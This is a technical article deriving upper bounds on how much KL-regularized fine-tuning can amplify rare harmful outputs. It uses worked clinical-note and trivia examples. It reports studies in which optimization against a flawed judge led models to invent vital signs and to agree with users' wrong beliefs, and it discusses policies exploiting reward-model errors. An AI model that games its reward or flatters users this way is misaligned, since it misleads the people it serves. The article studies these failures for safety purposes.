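# Harm bounds for exponentially tilted policies compared with arbitrary policies at the same KL divergence

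## Base distributions, tilting and the meaning of a harm guarantee

An exponentially tilted policy is a probability distribution made from an older, trusted one by multiplying the probability of each output by the exponential of a score and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. In machine learning, the trusted distribution is usually a language model before some round of optimization, and the score comes from a learned reward model, a test suite or another model acting as judge. The tilted policy exactly maximizes a very common objective, the expected score minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the starting model.

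A harm guarantee for such a model is an upper bound on how common some kind of harm can be after optimization. It is useful when developers know that the harm was rare beforehand but have optimized the model against a score that omits or misjudges it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that optimization can make a scoring error common even if the starting model almost never triggered it. Keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make the error more likely, even if the optimizer has no representation of the flaw. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) reports two cases in which a rare harm became much more common. In the first, the researchers trained a small language model to write clinical notes from doctor–patient transcripts, with another model judging completeness. The share of notes containing three or more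 invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after 128 updates, even though the researchers had first revised the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes from the starting model. In the second, a model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers computed the tilt exactly in this case, and wrong answers rose from 3.1% to 37.7%. Both harms grew about twelvefold. Whether a one-in-a-million harm could grow by a much larger factor depends on what one knows about the optimization.

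### The basic quantities

The *base distribution*, written $\pi_0$, is the trusted distribution over outputs before any selection or further training. An output $y$ can be a single reply or a whole sequence of actions, provided the environment stays fixed. Each prompt has its own base distribution, but the formulas below hold for one prompt at a time, so the notation omits it.

Suppose that for some patient visit the base model writes one of three notes: a short note with probability 0.70, a full note with probability 0.29, or a note padded with invented vital signs with probability 0.01. The *objective* $r$ is the score that the developers maximize. Here it measures completeness and is 0.2 for the short note, 0.6 for the full note and 1.0 for the padded one. The score does not include a check on whether the vital signs are real. Wahi counts both a missing check and a failed check as proxy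 error, and the bounds are the same for either.

The *harmful event* $H$ is the set of harmful outputs, here just the padded note, and its base probability is $p = \pi_0(H) = 0.01$. When harms differ in size, a *harm cost* $c(y) \ge 0$ replaces the event. If a clinician loses 1 minute to a short note, none to a full one and 50 to a padded one, the expected cost under the base is $0.70 + 0.50 = 1.2$ minutes.

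Now let training produce a new policy $\pi$ with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The *density ratio* $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ is an output's new probability divided by its old one: 0.71, 1.38 and 10 for the three notes. The largest of these, 10, is the *density-ratio cap*. The cap is useful because expected harm under the new policy is a reweighted average over the base:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,w(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \Big(\max_y w(y)\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

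In the example, the new cost is 5.5 minutes and the bound is 12. This step requires non-negative costs. If some outputs had negative costs, meaning benefits, the new policy could raise expected cost by producing them less often, which an upper cap on the ratios would not prevent.

A guarantee of this type is always relative to the base. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) builds one by clipping density ratios directly, and its first assumption is that the starting policy's risk is already below a chosen level. The guarantee is weak when little is known about the starting policy.

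The *KL divergence* of the new policy from the base is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken under the new policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the example, it is $-0.168 + 0.129 + 0.230 = 0.19$ nats. The direction of the KL matters, especially for rare harms. Averaging under the base instead gives 0.12 nats, and the padded note's tenfold rise lowers that total by 0.02. In the direction used throughout, the same rise contributes the largest term. Even in this direction, KL is an average, so an output can have a very large density ratio while KL stays modest, as long as the output remains uncommon. The set of policies whose KL from the base is at most a budget $\delta$ is called a *KL ball*.

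### Why the optimum is a tilt

The KL-penalized problem is to choose the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0),$$

where the *temperature* $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away from the base. Its unique solution is the exponential tilt

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The *normalizer* $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one substitution. By the definition of the tilt, $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} = Z\,\pi^*(y)$, so for any policy $\pi$ with finite KL from the base

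$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, since $\log t \le t - 1$, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the tilt $\pi^*$ attains the maximum, $\beta\log Z$. Dandapanthula and colleagues give this argument for finite output spaces. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result more generally from the non-negativity of KL alone. The only condition on the score is that $Z$ be finite, which holds whenever the objective has an upper limit.

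The identity also implies that a policy $\pi$ other than the tilt $\pi^*$ falls short of the best achievable value by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$. This shortfall is the *optimality gap*, $\varepsilon$.

Papers define $\beta$ differently. Here it is a temperature, but Dandapanthula and colleagues use it for the inverse temperature, so a larger $\beta$ means more optimization. Their trivia result at $\beta = 4$ therefore corresponds to $\beta = 0.25$ here. Anyone combining a bound from one paper with a setting from another should first check that both use the same convention, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent.

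Here is the tilt of the three notes at $\beta = 0.5$.

| Note | Base probability | Objective | exp(r/β) | Tilted probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.70 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.502 | 0.72 |
| Full | 0.29 | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.463 | 1.60 |
| Padded | 0.01 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.036 | 3.55 |

The normalizer is 2.081. The average objective rises from 0.324 to 0.413 at a KL of 0.094 nats, so the penalized value is $0.413 - 0.047 = 0.366$, which matches $\beta\log Z$. The base has no penalty, so its penalized value is 0.324 and its optimality gap is 0.042. The padded note becomes three and a half times as likely, and the clinician's expected loss rises from 1.2 to about 2.3 minutes. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 would raise the padded note's share of outputs to 16% and the KL to 0.69 nats.

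### A hard limit instead of a penalty

Some developers fix a KL budget and maximize the objective inside it. They arrive at the same family of distributions. Suppose the tilt at temperature $\beta$ has a KL of exactly $\delta$, and take any other policy $\pi$ within the budget. Since the tilt maximizes the penalized value,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \beta\,\big(\delta - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r].$$

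No policy in the KL ball achieves a higher objective than the tilted policy. The parameter $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the KL limit, the rate at which the best achievable objective rises as the limit is relaxed. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, derive the same tilted form by setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero.

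A suitable temperature exists for every budget that binds. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the derivative of the tilt's KL with respect to $\lambda$ is $\lambda$ times the variance of the objective under the tilt, so the KL increases continuously from zero as the temperature falls. It approaches $\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the base probability of the top-scoring outputs. For the three notes, this limit is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. A budget above the limit does not constrain the optimum, which puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs.

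Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, limits the KL divergence averaged over prompts, so a single multiplier applies to every prompt. A prompt on which the objective varies a lot can therefore have a KL far above the average. The temperature is the same for every prompt, so it is safer to reason from than the average KL.

### Where the form appears

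According to Dymetman, work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered exponential tilting, which had already appeared in statistical physics, as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and in control theory in the 2000s.

Its best-known use today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of outputs and then train the policy to score well on it. The usual reason for adding a KL penalty, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice, the penalty is computed for each token as the difference between the log-probabilities that the new and old models assign to it. These differences sum to the log density ratio of the whole reply, so the token-level penalty and the formula above agree on average. *Unifying ICL,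 SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that training on automatically checkable answers uses the same objective with a different source of reward. It also notes that popular training algorithms optimize surrogates that only approximate this objective. A network trained with them is therefore at best close to a tilt.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that dropped the KL penalty, and the proof above does not apply to those. Even when the penalty is used, the paper considers it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. That seems right, and a harm bound only requires that the damage be limited.

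Readers can also mistake which model is the base. Some developers periodically reset the reference to the latest trained model and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ ideal rounds of this are equivalent to a single tilt of the original model at temperature $\beta/k$. Three rounds at temperature 0.5 are therefore equivalent to one round at about 0.167, even though the nominal penalty never changes. A bound that uses a harm rate measured on the original model must use the lower temperature.

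Soft best-of-N sampling also approximates the tilt, without any training. It draws $N$ candidate outputs from the base model and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Phan and colleagues show that the distribution of the chosen output converges to the tilt as $N$ grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the same weights to pools of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, as an idealized stand-in for KL-penalized training.

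### Two worst cases for one model

The running example is a base model that produces some harmful output with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ per request. Developers optimize it for an objective that ranges from 0 to 1, at temperature $\beta = 0.5$. The *range-to-temperature ratio* $a$ is the objective's maximum minus its minimum, divided by $\beta$, so here $a = 2$. The optimized model's KL divergence from the base is at most 0.5 nats.

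For an exact tilt that last figure follows from the others. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval of length $R$ is at most $R^2/4$, and integrating the derivative of the KL from $\lambda = 0$ up to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \parallel \pi_0) \;\le\; \frac{R^2}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2\beta^2} = \frac{a^2}{8} = 0.5.$$

Someone who knows only the KL divergence must bound harm by the worst expected harm over every policy in the KL ball. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem for decades because their models of the world might be slightly wrong. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, review this work, from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent in macroeconomics to the general solution by Thomas Breuer and Imre Csiszár. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats the problem with the KL divergence taken in the same direction as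 here. The resulting bound holds for any policy in the ball, including one designed by an adversary, but it requires some control on the size of the harm. *What's in a ball?* (2015) warns that when losses are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, even a tiny KL ball contains distributions with infinite expected loss.

The worst policy in the ball is itself an exponential tilt, because maximizing expected harm under a KL limit is the constrained problem from above with $c$ in place of $r$. So knowing that a policy has the tilted form does not tighten the harm bound unless we also know the range of the objective and the temperature. A KL limit alone fixes neither, and when the harm is very rare, the worst policy within the limit is an extremely sharp tilt toward it.

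Someone who knows $a$ and that the model is a tilt can instead take the worst case over all tilts of objectives with that range at that temperature. The objective may still favour the harmful output as strongly as its range allows. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, states that if the objective stays within $\pm B$, every density ratio of the tilt lies between $e^{-2B/\beta}$ and $e^{2B/\beta}$. Adding a constant to the objective leaves the tilt unchanged, so an objective on $[0,1]$ counts as $B = 1/2$. In the running example, no output therefore becomes more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as before.

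The lower limit keeps every output at least 0.135 times as likely as it was under the base, so even an objective that penalizes the harm as heavily as its range allows cannot remove it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that under a KL penalty the optimal policy keeps some probability of bad outputs whenever the base has any.

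At ten million requests a day, the base model causes about ten harmful outputs. If we know only a new policy's KL divergence from the base model, that number could be as high as roughly half a million. If we also know that the policy is a tilt with $a = 2$, it is at most 74.

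## Bounding harm from the KL figure alone

The worst case of half a million harmful outputs in ten million requests, or about 5%, depends only on the base harm rate, $p = 10^{-6}$, and the KL budget, $\delta = 0.5$ nats. The calculation ignores everything about an output except whether it is harmful.

Let $q = \pi(H)$ be the new policy's harm probability. Sorting the terms of the KL sum into harmful and safe outputs gives an exact identity:

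$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0) = d(q \parallel p) + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_H \parallel \pi_{0,H}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \parallel \pi_{0,S}).$$

The subscripts $H$ and $S$ mark each policy's distribution over its harmful or its safe outputs alone, rescaled to sum to one. The first term is the KL divergence between two coins, one landing on "harm" with probability $q$ and the other with probability $p$:

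$$d(q \parallel p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The other two terms cannot be negative, so $d(q \parallel p) \le \delta$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence.

As $q$ rises from $p$ to 1, $d(q \parallel p)$ rises steadily from 0 to $\log(1/p)$. The worst possible harm probability is therefore the $q$ at which $d(q \parallel p) = \delta$. If $\delta$ is at least $\log(1/p)$, or 13.8 nats here, the worst case is $q = 1$ and the KL figure gives no protection. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (Issa, Esposito and Gastpar, 2019) proves this bound and shows that no bound that depends only on $p$ and $\delta$ can be tighter.

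The equation has no closed-form solution, but bisection between $p$ and 1 finds $q$ to within one millionth in twenty steps. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends the same method for finding $p$ when $q$ is known. In the running example, the left side is 0.492 at $q = 0.05$ and 0.503 at $q = 0.051$, and the solution is 0.0507. A policy within half a nat of the base can therefore be harmful 5.1% of the time, about 50,000 times as often as the base.

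Some formulas avoid the numerical step but give looser bounds. Issa and colleagues reduce the problem to a quadratic equation. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) collects several others, including a refinement of Pinsker's inequality. The ordinary Pinsker inequality limits the change in any event's probability to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

| Upper bound on $q$ at $\delta = 0.5$ | $p = 10^{-6}$ | $p = 10^{-9}$ |
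|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Quadratic equation | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| $(\delta + \log 2)/\log(1/p)$ | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Refined Pinsker, $p + \sqrt{\delta/\log(1/p)}$ | 19.0% | 15.5% |
| Pinsker, $p + \sqrt{\delta/2}$ | 50% | 50% |

Papers on language model safety tend to use the last row. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, bound the change in average harm by $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses the looser bound $\sqrt{2\delta}$ for tidiness, which allows a change of 100% at half a nat. Pinsker's inequality is fine for common harms, but its error term does not shrink with $p$, so for a one-in-a-million harm it makes little use of the most useful thing the developers know, which is that the harm is rare.

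### Why a safer base barely helps

For small $p$ the equation is very nearly

$$q \approx \frac{\delta + h(q)}{\log(1/p)}, \qquad h(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q).$$

Leaving out the entropy term $h(q)$ gives the rough scaling $\delta/\log(1/p)$. Making a one-in-a-million output certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, so at half a nat the formula gives that output a probability of about 3.6%. The true worst case is somewhat higher, so the formula shows the trend but is not an upper bound.

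Since the base harm rate $p$ appears only inside a logarithm, making the base model safer lowers the worst case very little. Making it ten times safer lowers the worst case from 5.1% to 4.2%, and making it a million times safer still leaves it at 2.2%. Reaching 0.1% at the same KL would require a base harm rate of about $10^{-220}$.

Tightening the KL budget works better, and at 0.05 nats the worst case is 0.64%. But this is still too weak to be a useful guarantee for rare harms. To ensure that harm grows by no more than a factor $w$, the budget must be at most about $p\,(w\log w - w + 1)$. A tilt with $a = 2$ increases harm by at most a factor of 7.4, and guaranteeing the same limit from the KL alone would require a budget below 8.4 millionths of a nat.

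### The policy that attains the worst case

The identity above also shows which policy is worst. All of that policy's KL divergence comes from $d(q \parallel p)$, so the last two terms are zero and the relative frequencies within the harmful outputs and within the safe outputs don't change. Every harmful output becomes about 50,700 times as likely, and every safe output becomes 0.949 times as likely.

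This is the exponential tilt for an objective that scores 1 on harm and 0 on everything else. Its range-to-temperature ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between those two factors:

$$a = \log\frac{q\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-q)} \approx 10.9.$$

With an objective on $[0,1]$, a developer would get this policy by training at a temperature of 0.092. At the running example's temperature of 0.5, $a$ is 2, and no exact tilt can get close to this policy. If a developer reports a KL of 0.5 nats without the temperature and the objective's range, the worst case remains 5.1% even for a perfectly optimized policy.

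Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, start from the tilted form, but their bound can still be too loose to exclude anything. They study training on automatically checkable answers and bound the change in safety by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the base average of $(w-1)^2$ for density ratio $w$. For the worst policy above, this divergence is about 2,570, so the bound is about 51, while a probability can change by at most 1. They also prove that safety does not change if reward and safety are statistically independent under the base. This conclusion is much stronger, but it requires evidence about how the objective scores harmful outputs, which a KL figure does not provide.

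### Harms of different sizes

For a harm cost $c(y)$, the starting point is the maximum of the KL-penalized problem, $\beta \log Z$. Put $c$ in place of $r$ and $1/t$ in place of $\beta$. Then no policy can have an expected cost, minus its KL over $t$, above $\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{tc}]$. Rearranging, and choosing the best $t$, gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \inf_{t>0}\; \frac{\delta + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{tc}]}{t}.$$

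*Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy* (2019) contains essentially this proof. Issa and colleagues show that the bound gives exactly the two-outcome solution when $c$ is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the best $t$ is 10.9, which is also the worst policy's $a$.

Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, prove that the bound is also tight for general costs, because a tilt by the cost attains it as long as the KL budget is small enough to bind. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) shows how to calculate this from samples. Here, that would mean weighting each sampled base output in proportion to $e^{tc}$, raising $t$ until the weights have a KL of $\delta$, and taking the weighted average cost. This works only if the sample contains harmful outputs. Ten thousand outputs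 from the running example's base would have a 99% chance of containing none, and the calculation would then return a worst case of zero.

Developers rarely know the whole cost distribution, and Gourgoulias and colleagues give versions of the bound that require less information. The clinical notes show how much each piece of information tightens the bound. Their mean cost under the base policy is 1.2 minutes, their largest cost is 50 minutes, and the trained policy has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the base.

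| Known about the cost under the base | Worst expected cost, minutes |
|---|---|
| Mean and range, Hoeffding version | 16.6 |
| Mean and range, two-outcome version | 8.3 |
| Mean, maximum and variance, Bennett version | 6.55 |
| Full distribution | 6.54 |

The trained policy's actual cost is 5.5 minutes. The second row is the easiest to use. The mean cost divided by the maximum serves as $p$, and solving for $q$ and multiplying by the maximum gives the bound. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that this is valid for any cost between zero and a known maximum. In this example, the KL bound is tighter than the 12 minutes that follows from the density-ratio cap of 10, because a padded note is not very rare. If padded notes were one in a million, the density-ratio cap would give the tighter bound.

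If costs have no maximum but large ones are rare enough, a simpler form is available. A cost is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter $\sigma^2$ if $\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{t(c-\mu)}] \le \sigma^2t^2/2$ for every $t$, where $\mu$ is its base mean. Putting this into the Donsker–Varadhan bound and minimizing over $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] \;\le\; \mu + \sqrt{2\sigma^2\delta}.$$

Mroueh states this inequality for rewards, where it limits how much any alignment method can gain at a given KL divergence, but it also holds for costs. When the cost is Gaussian, the bound is exact, and the worst case in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* is a Gaussian with the same variance and a higher mean.

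Using the variance for $\sigma^2$ is an easy mistake. Gourgoulias and colleagues show that the variance gives the right answer in the limit of very small KL, but for a rare event this means a KL well below $p$. In the running example the variance is about $10^{-6}$, which would put the worst case at 0.1%, about fifty times too low. A valid $\sigma^2$ is about $1/(2\log(1/p))$, or 0.036, which again gives the refined Pinsker figure of 19%.

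For sub-gamma tails, which are somewhat heavier, Mroueh adds a term proportional to $\delta$. If $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{tc}]$ is infinite for every positive $t$, as it is for the heavy-tailed losses mentioned earlier, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is infinite too.

### Which KL figure to use

All these bounds require the KL divergence from the new policy to the base policy, computed over the whole output for one prompt, but training logs often contain a different quantity.

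Many papers report KL per token, and a small per-token figure can add up to a large total over a whole reply. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tunes safety-trained models on school mathematics problems and adopts 0.3 nats per token as its main budget, because helpfulness drops consistently around that point. At this rate, a 47-token reply has a KL of 14.1 nats, which is enough to raise the worst-case probability of a one-in-a-million harm to 100%. The running example's 0.5 nats, spread over a 100-token reply, is 0.005 nats per token.

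The logged KL is also an average over prompts. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the two-outcome bound also holds for averages. If $\delta$ is the average KL and $p$ is the average base harm rate, the bound limits the average harm, but not the harm on any particular prompt. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is risky, with a base harm rate of $10^{-3}$, and the rest have no risk of harm. The average base rate is again $10^{-6}$. A policy that always causes harm on the risky prompts and matches the base policy on the others has a KL of 6.9 nats on each risky prompt, but its average KL is just 0.007, which would look like almost no change on a training dashboard. Anyone who can identify the risky prompts in advance should measure KL on them separately.

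The prompts should also resemble those in deployment. Latif and colleagues train with a safety instruction in the system prompt and evaluate without it. They caution that a small KL measured in one context does not bound harm in another.

If the logged KL is instead 0.5 nats in the other direction, averaged over base outputs, the worst case is 39%. Making the base safer does not lower this figure, because as $p$ goes to zero the worst case approaches $1 - e^{-\delta}$, which is also about 39%.

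Finally, the KL is usually estimated from samples. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that log density ratios can be very large on rare samples, which makes the estimate noisy. For the worst policy above, the log ratio is 10.8 on the 5.1% of outputs that are harmful and slightly negative on the rest. A batch of twenty outputs has a 35% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the estimated KL is negative. Clipping the log ratios reduces the noise but biases the estimate downwards. With a clip at 5, the measured KL would average 0.20 nats, and solving for $q$ with that figure would give 2.3%, less than half the policy's true harm rate.

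## Bounding harm when the system is an exact exponential tilt

Developers who know their system is an exact tilt with $a = 2$ can rule out the worst policy in the KL ball. They can derive the remaining worst case directly from the tilt formula.

### Limits on every density ratio

Suppose the objective runs from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$ over the outputs that the base can produce. Under the tilt, an output's density ratio is

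$$w(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The numerator lies between $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$ and $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. So does the normalizer $Z$, because it is the base average of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives

$$e^{-a} \;\le\; w(y) \;\le\; e^{a}.$$

Kang states this two-sided bound for language-model alignment, written in terms of the objective's range. Kang also points out that the tilt gives zero probability to exactly the outputs that have zero probability under the base, however high their scores.

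No tilt reaches both limits. The logarithm of $w(y)$ is $r(y)/\beta - \log Z$, so its values across all outputs span an interval of length $a$. That interval must contain zero because the ratios average to one under the base. If one output becomes nearly $e^a$ times as likely, the interval starts near zero and no other output becomes much less likely. For the three clinical notes, the ratios run from 0.72 to 3.55. The largest is about $e^{1.6}$ times the smallest, where 1.6 is the objective's range of 0.8 divided by the temperature of 0.5. Measuring $Z$ shows where the interval lies and can tighten the cap (see the next section).

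Summing over the outputs in any event shows that the event's probability changes by a factor between $e^{-a}$ and $e^a$. The proof doesn't depend on how harm is defined, so the same limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to test for.

### The odds bound

For common harms the factor $e^a$ is too generous. At $a = 2$ it would limit a harm with a base probability of 30% to 222%. Comparing harmful outputs with safe ones gives a better result, because $Z$ cancels:

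$$\frac{q}{1-q} \;=\; \frac{\sum_{y \in H} \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y \notin H} \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} \;\le\; e^{a}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The odds of harm grow by at most a factor of $e^a$. Solving for the probability,

$$q \;\le\; \frac{p\,e^{a}}{1-p+p\,e^{a}}.$$

The 30% harm can now reach at most 76%. In the running example, the bound is $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$, about 6,900 times lower than the 5.1% bound from the KL divergence.

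The inequality becomes an equality when the objective gives its highest score to every harmful output and its lowest score to every safe one, so no bound that uses only $p$ and $a$ can be tighter. In the running example, the tilt that reaches the bound has a KL divergence of only 8.4 millionths of a nat from the base, which would look like zero in a training log.

The bound also holds for each prompt, which a bound on average KL does not guarantee. On the risky prompts in the earlier example, where the base harm rate was $10^{-3}$, a tilt with $a = 2$ keeps the harm rate at or below 0.73%. Developers who know only the average base rate can still bound the average harm by using that rate as $p$, because the right-hand side is concave in $p$.

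### How much a tilt can reduce harm

The same comparison in the other direction gives

$$q \;\ge\; \frac{p\,e^{-a}}{1-p+p\,e^{-a}},$$

or roughly $e^{-a}p$ for a rare harm. In the running example this is $1.35 \times 10^{-7}$, or between one and two harmful outputs in ten million requests.

Reducing a harm a thousandfold requires $a$ to be at least 6.9, which for an objective on $[0,1]$ means a temperature of at most 0.145. At that temperature, another harm that the objective mistakenly rewards could become a thousand times as common. A developer who wants to eliminate a known harm without this risk would do better to use a filter or a different base distribution.

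### Costs, including heavy-tailed ones

For any cost $c(y) \ge 0$, the cap on density ratios gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[c] \le e^a\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$. This requires only that the base mean be finite.

Suppose that the minutes a clinician loses to a note follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with a minimum of 0.4 and a tail exponent of 1.5. The mean is 1.2 minutes, but the variance is infinite. Every KL ball around this base, however small, contains policies with infinite expected loss. A tilt with $a = 2$ has an expected loss of at most 8.9 minutes. It also increases the chance of losing more than any given number of minutes by a factor of at most 7.4.

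When the whole cost distribution is known, one can find the exact worst case. A tilt's expected cost exceeds some value $v$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(c-v)\,e^{r/\beta}]$ is positive. The objective that makes this as large as possible gives the top score to every output that costs more than $v$ and the bottom score to the rest. The highest expected cost that any tilt can reach is therefore the $v$ that solves

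$$v \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c] + (e^{a}-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\max(c-v,\,0)\big].$$

Statisticians call this solution an expectile of the cost distribution. When the cost is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the equation reduces to the odds bound. For the Pareto losses, the equation gives 3.05 minutes, about a third of the simpler bound.

If we know only the mean and the maximum, we can rescale the odds bound by the maximum, as with the two-outcome KL bound. For the three clinical notes, where $a = 1.6$, the mean alone gives a bound of 5.9 minutes, the mean and the maximum give 5.4, and the full distribution gives 3.1. The harm under the actual tilt is 2.3 minutes.

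The multiplicative bound fails if costs can be negative. Suppose half of the base model's outputs waste one minute and the other half save one. The mean cost is zero, so multiplying it by 7.4 gives a bound of zero. But a tilt with $a = 2$ that favours the wasteful outputs produces them 88% of the time, which raises the average cost to 0.76 minutes. The equation for $v$ still gives the right answer because its derivation does not use the sign of the cost. A developer who doesn't know the full distribution can add the largest possible saving to every cost, apply a bound for non-negative costs, and then subtract the saving. In this example, the multiplicative bound then gives 6.4 minutes, which is useless because no output wastes more than one minute. The version with a known maximum gives 0.76 minutes.

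### The KL and Rényi divergence of a tilt

The variance of an objective with range $R$ is at most $R^2/4$, which is why a tilt's KL is at most $a^2/8$. The same fact limits a more demanding family of measures. The *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha > 1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \parallel \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w^\alpha\big].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ gives more weight to large density ratios as $\alpha$ grows. It approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ falls to 1 and the logarithm of the maximum density ratio as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

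To bound it for a tilt, let $K(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\lambda r}]$. The second derivative of $K$ is the variance of the objective under the tilt at temperature $1/\lambda$, so it is at most $R^2/4$. The function $K(\lambda) - R^2\lambda^2/8$ is therefore concave, and it is zero at $\lambda = 0$. For such a function, multiplying the argument by $\alpha$ multiplies the value by at most $\alpha$. Setting $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and rearranging,

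$$D_\alpha(\pi^* \parallel \pi_0) = \frac{K(\alpha\lambda) - \alpha K(\lambda)}{\alpha-1} \;\le\; \frac{R^2\lambda^2}{8}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2-\alpha}{\alpha-1} = \frac{\alpha\,a^2}{8}.$$

Letting $\alpha$ fall to 1 recovers the KL limit.

Hölder's inequality turns a Rényi divergence into a harm bound:

$$q \;\le\; \big(p\,e^{D_\alpha}\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

In the running example, the best order is about 5.3, which gives a bound of 0.012%. This is far below the KL bound of 5.1% but about 16 times the odds bound, so there is no reason to use it for a single output.

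The Rényi bound is useful for harms that require many outputs together. Suppose that a harm requires a particular combination of 100 independently generated outputs, and that the base produces such a combination with probability $10^{-6}$. Each output comes from its own tilt with $a = 0.2$. The outputs jointly follow a single tilt whose objective is the sum of the 100 objectives, so $a$ is 20 and the odds bound is 99.8%. But Rényi divergences of independent outputs add up. Each is at most $0.005\alpha$, so the total is at most $0.5\alpha$ and the harm bound is again 0.012%. The odds bound is weak here because it allows all 100 log ratios to be at their maximum at once, which is very unlikely under the tilt when each top-scoring output is rare.

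### The same bounds in differential privacy

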